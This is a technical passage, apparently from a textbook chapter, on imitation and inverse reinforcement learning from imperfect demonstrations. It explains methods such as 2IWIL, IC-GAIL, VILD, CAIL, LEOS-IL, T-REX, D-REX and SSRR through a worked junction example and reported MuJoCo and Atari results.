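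To separate these explanations, they created FAIRL, an adversarial method that minimises forward KL between the full occupancy measures. FAIRL therefore matches states, as GAIL does, but uses the same direction of KL as cloning. They compared it with cloning and with a version of AIRL that, by their derivation, minimises reverse KL. These are the mean returns of policies trained on four demonstrations, when each policy took its most likely action.

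| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL version (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods performed about equally well, and far better than cloning, so matching the states appears to account for most of the advantage. With 32 demonstrations, they also came close to DAgger, even though they could not query the expert. The comparison is convincing for these tasks, but it used only three random seeds per setting. Ghasemipour and colleagues also chose which saved version of each policy to evaluate by its true return, which is normally unavailable to an imitation learner.

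The experiment doesn't settle whether concentrating on peaks helps. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that a test would need demonstrations with several distinct kinds of behaviour, and each of their datasets came from one trained expert. A pool of demonstrators who do the task differently would provide such data.

Ni and colleagues dispute that AIRL minimises reverse KL. They argue that the original method approximates forward KL between whole trajectories, with a bias. They also point out that the version in this comparison learns a policy but no reward, which may explain why it performed much better here than the original did in their tests.

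The demonstrations in this study contain randomness because the expert chose its actions partly at random. In every setting, each learner scored higher when it took its most likely action than when it sampled. On Ant with four demonstrations, for example, the AIRL version scored 6,024 with its most likely actions and 4,598 with sampled ones. As with the greedy clone, removing random variation helps when the most common behaviour is good.

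A learner can also match only the states, which is useful when the recordings don't include the demonstrator's actions. The state then has to contain whatever distinguishes good behaviour from bad. A learner that matched only visits to the junction wouldn't learn which way to turn, so it would have to match visits to the two roads beyond it. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with two cooperating players and three states in which the learners visit every state exactly as often as the experts. The experts earn an average reward of 2/3 per step, but the learners lose 1 per step because the reward depends on their actions.

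The target state distribution does not have to come from demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated target distributions with short scripts and trained simulated robots to match them. One arm learned to trace a wave in the air. Another, given a target made of lines and points in space, learned to push an object towards a goal, but performed much worse than RL could with the task's own reward. Still, a designer who scripts the target can leave out bad behaviour that a pool of recorded demonstrations may include.

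## Weighting demonstrations by confidence

Density matching copies the distribution of the data, including any bad behaviour. One remedy is to reweight the data so that good behaviour counts for more and bad behaviour for less, then run the same matching algorithm. Finding the weights is the difficult part. Wu and colleagues derive them from confidence scores that a labeller gives to some of the recorded state-action pairs. Later methods estimate them from a record of who produced each trajectory, or from a few rankings.

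### Turning scores into weights

Let *x* stand for a state-action pair and *p*(*x*) for its share of the pooled data. Wu and colleagues assume that a fraction α of the pool comes from an optimal policy and the rest from any number of worse ones:

*p*(*x*) = α·*p*_opt(*x*) + (1−α)·*p*_non(*x*).

The confidence score *r*(*x*) is the probability that *x* came from the optimal policy, which by Bayes' rule is α·*p*_opt(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Rearranging gives

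*p*_opt(*x*) = *r*(*x*)·*p*(*x*)/α.

Weighting each recorded pair by *r*/α therefore turns the pool into a sample of the optimal policy's behaviour. The average score across the pool equals α, so α can be calculated from the scores.

In the junction example, A stands in for the optimal policy. In the even mix, 45 of every 100 trips are left turns by A and 15 are left turns by B, so the score for Left is 45/60 = 0.75.

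| | Even mix | Uneven mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips from A (α) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score for Left | 0.75 | 0.429 |
| Score for Right | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Weight of a Left trip | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Weight of a Right trip | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Share of Left after weighting | 90% | 90% |
| Mean return | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A learner that matches the weighted data earns 9.2 from either mix, compared with 6.8 and 5.36 without weights. It does exactly as well as A because the weights undo the mixing but don't correct A's mistakes.

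The correct scores depend on the pool as well as on the behaviour. A Left trip should score 0.75 in the even mix but 0.429 in the uneven one, because A's trips are rarer there. A labeller may not know the pool's makeup, just as a basketball fan who can recognise a good pass may not know what fraction of the players are good. The damage from this kind of error can be small. If a labeller used the even mix's scores on the uneven mix, the weighted data would contain 81% Lefts and the learner would earn 8.50.

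### 2IWIL and IC-GAIL

The simplest algorithm puts the weights into GAIL's discriminator objective. The discriminator maximises the average of log *D*(*x*) over the learner's pairs plus the average of (*r*/α)·log(1−*D*(*x*)) over the demonstrated pairs, and the policy trains against the discriminator as before. However, this algorithm uses only scored pairs, which Wu and colleagues assume are scarce.

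Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), starts by predicting the missing scores. It trains a classifier whose output *c*(*x*) estimates the probability that *x* came from the optimal policy. With the usual logistic loss, a pair with score *r* contributes

−*r*·log *c* − (1−*r*)·log(1−*c*) = *r*·log((1−*c*)/*c*) − log(1−*c*).

The last term doesn't contain *r*, so pairs without scores can help estimate its average. This makes the estimate less noisy when few pairs have scores. The second step runs weighted GAIL on the whole pool, using the given scores where they exist and the predicted ones elsewhere.

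Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues' other method, IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence), predicts no scores. It leaves the pool as it is and adds bad behaviour to the learner's side of the comparison. The discriminator has to distinguish the pool from the mixture

α·*p*_learner(*x*) + (1−α)·*p*_non(*x*).

The pool contains the same bad part, so the two can match only if the learner's behaviour equals *p*_opt. The algorithm has no separate sample of bad behaviour, so it weights the scored pairs by 1−*r* to get one. In the even mix, B's Lefts make up 15% of all trips and B's Rights 35%. The learner contributes the other half. To reach the pool's totals of 60% Left and 40% Right, it has to add 45% Lefts and 5% Rights, the same proportions as A's policy.

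This comparison becomes insensitive when α is small. In the uneven mix, the learner contributes only a fifth of its side of the comparison. Even if it always turned Left, that side would contain 44% Lefts, compared with 42% in the pool, and the discriminator would have little difference to detect. In practice, Wu and colleagues therefore raise the learner's share to at least 0.7 and shrink the bad part to match, which moves the theoretical target back towards the pool. At a share of 0.7, perfect matching gives 73% Left and a return of 7.83 for the even mix, and 47% Left and 5.77 for the uneven one.

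### Tests with a simulated labeller

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant, Swimmer and Hopper. For each task, they trained an optimal policy with TRPO and saved two intermediate versions. The three policies contributed equal numbers of state-action pairs, so about 33% of the data was optimal. A classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, rather than a person, scored a random 20% of the pairs. The paper lists dataset sizes ranging from 2,500 pairs for HalfCheetah to only 20 for Hopper.

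Both methods clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL trained on the same pool. Weighted GAIL trained on only the scored pairs beat unweighted GAIL trained on those pairs in every task, but stayed well short of the optimal policy. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the optimal one, it reached about 0.2 on Walker and at least 0.4 on the other tasks. Performance also rose with the number of unscored pairs, which supports including them.

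IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. This is somewhat surprising because, with α at 33% and a learner's share of 0.7, slightly less than half the behaviour in its theoretical target is optimal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't explain why it did so little harm.

They also added random Gaussian noise to the scores on Ant, and both methods still performed well. They take this as evidence that the methods can work with human labellers. Independent noise is a mild test, though, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over many pairs, and a person's errors are more likely to share a direction. Some of these shared errors are harmless. For example, a labeller who halves every score also halves the estimate of α, so 2IWIL's weights stay the same. But a labeller who adds 0.1 to every score reduces the weighted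 share of Lefts from 90% to 85% in the even mix, and to 74% in the uneven one. The effect is larger when good behaviour is rare because most of the extra weight goes to bad trips.

### A noise level for each demonstrator

VILD, the method of Tangkaratt and colleagues, uses the demonstrators' identities instead of scores. It assumes that everyone intends the optimal action but executes it with some noise. In the standard version, the executed action follows a bell curve centred on the intended one, and the curve is narrower for more skilled demonstrators.

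VILD jointly estimates a reward function, each demonstrator's noise level, and the intended action behind each recorded action. The inferred intention stays close to the recorded action when the demonstrator has little noise, and moves towards actions the current reward function rates more highly when the demonstrator is noisy. A policy is then trained on the learned reward by RL. To speed up learning, VILD samples demonstrators with low estimated noise more often, which is a form of confidence weighting applied to each demonstrator as a whole.

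Tangkaratt and colleagues simulated ten demonstrators by adding noise to an optimal policy, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. Several demonstrators performed very badly. The table gives mean returns, with those of the average and best demonstrator for comparison.

| Task | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL | VILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,546 | 4,311 | 551 | 341 | 4,559 |
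| Ant | 1,033 | 3,985 | 209 | 1,417 | 3,719 |
| Walker | 1,904 | 4,651 | 1,410 | 1,534 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 2,946 | 5,220 | 284 | 4,274 | 3,781 |

On HalfCheetah, only three of the ten demonstrators had returns above 2,000, yet VILD outperformed all ten. Good demonstrators can be a minority here because the bad ones' errors are scattered around the right action. Preferential sampling helped a great deal on this task, where VILD's return without it was 1,848. On Humanoid it lowered the return, and VILD without it earned 4,840, more than AIRL.

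In a harder test, the noise grew over time and with the size of the action, as it does in human movement. VILD models such noise incorrectly, but its returns remained between 3,115 and 4,600. The noise was centred on the optimal action, though, so the method's main assumption still held.

A simplified version of the model shows the effect of that assumption at the junction. Suppose both drivers intend the same turn, and each slips with a personal probability of at most one half. If the intended turn is Left, the best-fitting slip rates within that limit are 10% for A and 50% for B. If it is Right, they are 50% for A and 30% for B. For 100 trips from the even mix, the log-likelihoods are −50.9 for Left and −65.2 for Right. For the uneven mix, they are −62.0 and −62.7. Left has the higher likelihood in both cases, though only narrowly in the second, and a learner that executes the inferred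 intention without slips earns 10.

The model selects Left because it uses consistency as a measure of skill, and A is more consistent than B. It keeps selecting Left until A's share of the trips falls to about 18%, whereas the greedy clone switches to Right once that share falls below a third. But if B always turned Right, the model would rate B as a driver who never makes mistakes. It would then select Right even if A and B made equal numbers of trips, and the learner would earn 2.

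### Tuning the weights with a few rankings

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAIL, a framework that searches for weights that produce a good learner, without making any such assumption about how demonstrators err. CAIL evaluates the learner with a function called the outer loss. In the paper's implementation, a person ranks a small number of trajectories, and the outer loss penalises a learned reward that ranks them differently.

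Each iteration has three steps.

1. Take a trial training step of AIRL on the weighted demonstrations, and check how well the resulting reward reproduces the ranking.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the outer loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
3. Discard the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

The outer loss decreases at every iteration if the learning rate is small enough and the imitation step never moves the model toward a worse ranking. The proof covers only the ranking loss, which can fall without the return improving much. At the junction, suppose a judge correctly ranks one Left trip above one Right trip. Once the weighted data contain slightly more Lefts than Rights, the learned reward gives the same ranking and the loss falls to zero, but a soft-optimal learner may still earn little more than 6.

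The four tasks were Reacher, Ant, and carrying a bottle past an obstacle with a simulated robot arm and with a real one. The experiments used ranks for 5% of the trajectories, which is ten of the 200 in Reacher. In Reacher and Ant, one fifth of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from four worse ones. CAIL had the highest mean return in all four tasks. Its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant in Reacher (p < 0.001) and on the real arm (p = 0.02), but not in Ant (p = 0.14) or on the simulated arm (p = 0.10). Without the optimal demonstrations, its lead in Ant became significant (p = 0.007).

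The closest competitor in Ant and on the simulated arm was 2IWIL. It needs scores, so Zhang and colleagues spaced them evenly along the ranking, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. They suspect that 2IWIL did worse because this spacing was wrong. The comparison is fair for someone who has only rankings, but it is weak evidence of how 2IWIL performs with good scores.

CAIL still needs demonstrations that contain something useful, and it assumes that the learner and the demonstrators have the same dynamics.

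### Shared good and bad behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also models demonstrations as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, but uses almost no labels. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two components, one optimal and one suboptimal. The demonstrators differ only in their expertise level, which is the fraction of their state-action pairs that comes from the optimal component. As with VILD, the learner has to know which demonstrator produced each pair.

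This record lets the algorithm learn from an easier task, guessing who produced each pair. A pair typical of good behaviour probably came from someone with high expertise. Given a set of expertise levels, a formula converts the probability that a pair is good into the probability that each person produced it. The algorithm trains its scoring network by using this formula to turn the network's scores into guesses about the demonstrator. It then re-estimates each person's expertise as the fraction of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. It starts from random expertise levels and restarts if the estimates end up nearly equal.

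In the even mix, A produced 75% of the Lefts and 12.5% of the Rights. If Left is always good and Right always bad, expertise levels of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B explain these shares exactly, because 0.9 is 75% of 0.9 + 0.3, and 0.1 is 12.5% of 0.1 + 0.7. A learner that follows these scores always turns Left and earns 10, more than A. But the data fit equally well if everything A does is good and everything B does is bad, in which case the learner would again earn 9.2. Pan and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that some pairs come only from the good component and others only from the bad one.

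The algorithm then trains a policy, using the scores as its reward. During this stage it keeps training the scoring network, with the policy's own behaviour as bad examples and the highest-scoring demonstrations as good ones. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes hard to distinguish from the good demonstrations, so the algorithm stops relabelling the demonstrations once their labels stabilise.

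The experiments used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. When expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the first stage sorted good from bad pairs with more than 99.9% accuracy, and the learner received at least twice as much reward as every competing method without access to the true labels. The researchers built each dataset by mixing pairs from two saved policies in the stated proportions, so the data satisfied the model's central assumption by construction. Real people rarely switch between a shared good policy and a shared bad one at every step.

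### When good behaviour is rare and unlabelled

In Pan and colleagues' other, much harder test, expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, so 90% of the data was bad. The table compares LEOS-IL with GAIL trained on the full dataset, robust imitation learning (RIL, a 2020 method), and GAIL trained only on the truly optimal pairs, which a real user could not identify.

| Task | GAIL, all data | RIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal pairs only |
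|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 37 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

RIL also sorts the demonstrations without labels, but it assumes that most of them are good. When most are bad, it mistakes the bad group for the good one. At the junction, it would identify Right as the good turn in the uneven mix.

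The learner needs some outside information because the mixture model is symmetric. Expertise levels of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, with Left as the good turn, fit the trips exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.7 with Right as the good turn. A learner with the labels reversed earns 2. So Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five pairs, and reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. They found that a single check worked about as well.

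Relying on one check is riskier when the sorting is poor. On Walker, the first stage classified 86% of pairs correctly in the harder test. If the expert checks one random pair, there is a 14% chance that it was misclassified, and the check would then reverse labels that were mostly right. With five checks, the chance of this reversal falls to about 2%.

Only 43% to 79% of the pairs that the first stage labelled good were actually good, depending on the task. Relabelling during the second stage raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. On Ant, the return was 5,932 with relabelling and 3,316 without it.

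Relabeling requires choosing what fraction of the pairs to treat as good. Pan and colleagues set this fraction to the true share of optimal data, which a real user would have to guess. On Ant, where the true share was 10%, setting the fraction to 5% made almost no difference, but the return fell to 3,663 at 15% and 1,757 at 20%. The method's first stage estimated the demonstrators' average expertise on Ant at about 20%, so a user who relied on that estimate would have done only slightly better than ordinary GAIL.

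## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

CAIL uses a few rankings to adjust the weights of the demonstrations, but it still learns its reward by imitating them. Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) learns the reward directly from the rankings. Brown, Goo and colleagues designed it for cases where every demonstration may be poor and the learner should outperform the best one (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019).

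According to the T-REX paper, most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrators appear close to optimal. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Suppose three cyclists ride at 10, 15 and 20 kilometres per hour, and a judge ranks the faster ones higher. For all three to appear close to optimal, the reward has to favour speeds in that range. To explain the ranking, it has to rise with speed from 10 to 20, and if it keeps rising after that, a learner that optimises it will ride faster than anyone in the data. A ranking without ties also rules out the all-zero reward.

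However, the ranking constrains the reward only at the speeds in the data. A reward that peaks at 20 and then falls would fit the ranking equally well, so outperforming the best demonstration depends on how the fitted reward behaves at speeds not in the data. Brown and colleagues suggest that fitting many comparisons at once pushes the network towards features that track quality in general. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

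### The Bradley-Terry loss

T-REX uses a neural network that assigns a reward *r̂*(*s*) to each state. The predicted return *R̂*(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of these rewards over its states. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two predicted returns into the probability that the second trajectory is better:

P(τ₂ better than τ₁) = exp(*R̂*(τ₂)) / [exp(*R̂*(τ₁)) + exp(*R̂*(τ₂))].

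The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct order. If the predicted returns are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better trajectory's predicted return is 3 higher, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it is 3 lower, the loss is 3.05. Each training step raises the rewards of states in the better trajectory and lowers those of states in the worse one, and the steps are larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct order. States that appear equally often in both cancel out. Developers also use this loss to train language models on human preferences.

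The formula is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories in the denominator instead of every possible one. Fitting the reward therefore becomes ordinary classification and doesn't require planning or running a policy. It also doesn't require the demonstrators' actions, because the reward depends only on states.

Twelve ranked trajectories give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore cuts random snippets from the trajectories and ranks each pair of snippets in the same order as the trajectories they came from. This can produce thousands of labeled pairs, though some labels are wrong because a good game can contain a bad stretch. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. They also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse game, which improved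 results. This rule avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one and encourages rewards that increase as a game progresses.

Once the reward is fixed, an RL algorithm trains a policy to maximise it. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like TRPO, limits how far each update can change the policy.

### One ranked pair at the junction

Suppose a judge ranks one Left trip above one Right trip. If *g* is the learned reward for Left minus the learned reward for Right, the loss is log(1 + exp(−*g*)), which keeps falling as *g* grows. Training therefore makes *g* positive, and its size depends only on when training stops. A learner that takes the turn with the higher learned reward always goes Left and earns 10.

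The result is the same for the even and the uneven mix, because the comparison doesn't depend on how often drivers took each turn. T-REX needs most of the judgements to be correct, but it doesn't need most of the choices to be good, as IRL did. If the judge gets 15% of comparisons wrong, the fitted gap approaches ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 as the number of comparisons grows, which still favours Left.

Knowing which driver is better would also be enough. If every trip by A ranks above every trip by B, Left ranks above Right in 63% of the pairs and below it in 3%. In the rest, both drivers took the same turn. The fitted gap is ln(0.63/0.03) = 3.04. But the junction example cannot illustrate extrapolation, because a Left trip is already the best possible.

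### Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true score and saved copies of it during training. These copies, mostly far from skilled, supplied 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by true score. The reward network's input was the game screen with the score and number of lives hidden, so the network could not use those numbers to rank the demonstrations.

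The table compares T-REX with GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), a version of cloning that first infers the missing actions. Scores are means over 30 games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
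| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the score. It scored zero on Hero, where the player must get through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. The scores are for the best of three training runs, so someone who can't use the true score to pick the best run might do worse.

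The predicted returns also tracked the true scores of much better playthroughs that were not in the network's training data for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The match was weaker for the other three games.

### Running robots

In three MuJoCo tasks, the aim is to move forward as far as possible. Brown and colleagues again saved trajectories from a PPO agent as it learned, and kept only the worst ones. The table shows the distance travelled for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations in each task. The last column shows the distance travelled by a PPO agent trained on the true reward.

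| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, T-REX nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. With the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, which showed crawling, the learner also crawled, but faster. It had learned that covering more ground was better, but not that an upright gait covers more. On Ant, the predicted returns matched the true ones less closely, and with the larger set of demonstrations the learner travelled much less far than the best demonstration.

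In these tasks, Brown and colleagues added the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces to the learned reward, although they found that this penalty alone does not make the robots move forward.

They also tried replacing the rankings with the order in which the agent had produced the trajectories, assuming that later ones are better. Most results were similar. With the worst nine HalfCheetah demonstrations, for example, the learner travelled 51.4. A recording of someone practising might therefore be enough if the person is improving.

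### People as players and judges

Trained agents are convenient demonstrators because successive copies of one agent tend to differ mainly in how much training they have had. Brown and colleagues also used games by novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX outscored the best human game on Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and got zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice reached 2,600. Both games, like Hero, require navigating a maze.

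In most of these experiments the rankings were perfect. To find out how many errors T-REX can tolerate, Brown and colleagues took the worst Hopper demonstrations and repeatedly swapped neighbours in their ranking. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also watched pairs of Atari demonstrations and picked the better one. Six workers judged each pair. The majority answer became the label, and pairs without a clear majority were dropped. The majority's accuracy on the remaining pairs ranged from 59% for Enduro to 88% for Breakout, though the paper's main text gives the range as 63% to 88%. With these labels, T-REX still outscored the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

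Label accuracy alone did not determine which five games these were. On Beam Rider, only 63% of the labels were correct, yet the learner scored 3,457, slightly more than with perfect rankings. On Pong, 80% were correct, but the score fell from −2 with perfect rankings to −13. The 15% figure from Hopper is therefore not a general threshold. Labelling took relatively little work. An earlier method that collected preferences during policy training used 3,400 labels per game, though those labels came from the true reward, not from people.

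### How much of the gap is due to data quality

The Atari table doesn't isolate the value of ranking poor players instead of imitating them, because GAIL was struggling for other reasons. Brown and colleagues trained it on ten games from the best snapshot alone, because it was very sensitive to poor demonstrations, and it still learned almost nothing. They cite tests by Tucker and colleagues (2018) in which adversarial IRL methods failed on Atari even with nearly optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. GAIL's low scores therefore don't measure how much poor demonstrations hurt imitation.

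The running tasks are a fairer comparison because GAIL can learn them from good demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, T-REX travelled more than five times as far as GAIL. On Hopper, GAIL, which uses no rankings, travelled farther than the best demonstration in every set. With the middle set, it also travelled slightly farther than T-REX (11.0 against 10.1). GAIL may do well on Hopper because an episode ends when the robot falls, so almost any reward that keeps it upright will increase the distance.

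Researchers have to keep the method fixed and change the data to isolate the effect of quality. Pan and colleagues did this for GAIL in both their harder and easier tests. The table shows the easier test, where half the state-action pairs came from an optimal policy.

| Task | GAIL, whole pool | GAIL, optimal pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,387 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,036 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 77 | 294 |
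| Walker | 949 | 3,703 |

Removing the bad half of the data roughly tripled or quadrupled the return. Poor demonstrations therefore substantially harm adversarial imitation in tasks where it otherwise works. The experiment didn't include T-REX, so it doesn't show how much rankings could reduce this harm.

### What the reward had captured

A high score does not prove that the network learned what the players were trying to do. On Pong, T-REX beat the best demonstration, but Brown and colleagues found that its learned reward had overfitted and favored long games without a clear winner. The demonstrators mostly lost, so longer games in the data indicated better play. Once a learner can keep the ball in play, however, rewarding long games does not train it to win.

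On Q\*bert, the predicted returns matched the true scores poorly, yet the learner scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. This was probably a fortunate side effect of maximising an inaccurate reward.

Both cases raise the possibility that the reward mostly encourages survival. Before training the policy, Brown and colleagues passed the predicted rewards through a function that makes them all positive, so every extra moment of play adds to the total reward. In a follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained agents without demonstrations, using only a reward of 1 per time step. In five of the seven games tested, these agents scored more than the best demonstration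 given to T-REX, and on Beam Rider they scored 5,584, more than T-REX.

Outscoring the best demonstration was therefore easy in several games. The results on Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing evidence that T-REX learned something about the task. A player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and an agent trained on the survival reward scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, compared with T-REX's 587 and 747. On Breakout, T-REX scored about three times as much as the survival agent.

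### Rankings made from noise

The follow-up paper introduces disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which doesn't need a judge to rank the demonstrations. The method assumes that a cloned policy gets worse as its actions become more random.

1. Clone the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
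3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy ones on top.
4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, and train a policy on the reward.

Features that become more common as noise increases get a low reward, and those that become rarer get a high one. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't matter. Adding noise also exposes the learner to failures that none of the demonstrators committed.

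At the junction, adding noise gives no improvement over maximum-entropy IRL. We can see this by comparing trips from a clone that samples its turns with purely random trips. For the even mix, the clone goes Left and the random driver goes Right in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 20%. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405, the same as with maximum-entropy IRL. For the uneven mix, the gap is ln(0.21/0.29) = −0.323, which also matches, and a greedy learner earns 2. Random driving earns 6 on average and the uneven mix's clone earns only 5.36, so the artificial ranking wrongly places the clone above random driving.

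Brown and colleagues state that the demonstrations have to be better than random behaviour. They consider this a weak requirement, which is reasonable for a running robot, since random joint movements don't produce a run. It is less safe to assume the requirement is met when demonstrators share a systematic mistake.

### Conditions for beating the demonstrators

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a learned reward is certain to lead to better-than-demonstrator performance. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features plus an error of at most *e* in any state, and the learned reward is the weighted sum. The absolute weights add up to at most 1. Let *d* be the largest difference, over all features, between the feature expectations of the learner and those of the optimal policy. The learner's return then falls short of the optimal return by at most

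*d* + 2*e*/(1−γ),

where the first term covers the difference in features and the second covers the accumulated error in the reward. If the demonstrators' average return falls short by more than this, the learner beats them.

With γ = 0.99 and *e* = 0.01, the second term is 2. Even a learner that matched the optimal policy's features perfectly would be guaranteed to outperform only demonstrators whose return is more than 2 below the optimal policy's. The condition shows what has to go right, but nobody can check it in practice because it depends on the true reward and the optimal policy.

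Rankings help by reducing *e*. A single optimal demonstration shows which behaviour is best, but not how the alternatives compare. Brown and colleagues calculate that if comparisons were random and correct, each would rule out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of the wrong rewards. Real comparisons are less informative because many of the 66 pairs among 12 demonstrations follow from others. For example, if the first demonstration beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third.

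### D-REX in practice

Each MuJoCo task used a single suboptimal demonstration of 1,000 steps, and each Atari game used ten demonstrations. D-REX generated 100 artificially ranked trajectories per task from these demonstrations. The table compares D-REX with cloning and with the survival reward.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloning | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
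| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it also did worse than the clone it started from. On Hopper, GAIL again did well without rankings, scoring 2,700. As with T-REX, these results are from the best of three training runs.

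For Atari, Brown and colleagues set part of the rankings by hand. In some games the agent learned to wait at the start screen and collect small rewards forever. To prevent this, they added four recordings of doing nothing to each game's data and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

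### When noise does not lower performance steadily

Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's return against the noise level and found that it fell almost everywhere as noise increased, but by varying amounts. A running robot might tolerate 20% random actions and fall over at 40%, after which more noise makes little difference. D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it treats a harmless increase in noise the same as one that makes the robot fall.

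*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) makes this objection precise. If three trajectories are ranked and the returns of the first and last are fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the middle return is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% would then produce the same returns as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%. This argument somewhat overstates the problem because it assumes each return can be set independently. In D-REX, one network computes all three from the states, and trajectories with 0% and 1% noise contain almost the same states, so the network will usually give them similar returns.

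Chen and colleagues also measured how the performance of trained agents falls as noise increases in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. An S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. The steepness and position of the curve differed from task to task.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve before it learns the final reward.

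1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations to get a first policy and a first reward.
2. Add noise to the policy, and use the first reward to estimate the return of each noisy trajectory.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these estimates as a function of the noise level.
4. Train a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward is close to the height of the curve at its noise level.

The loss in the last step is the squared difference between the total reward and the curve, so it depends on the amount of deterioration as well as the order. The curve also smooths out erratic estimates from the first reward.

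AIRL's reward is most reliable near the behaviour of its own policy, so it is unreliable for very noisy trajectories. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during training so that the discriminator is trained on a wider range of states.

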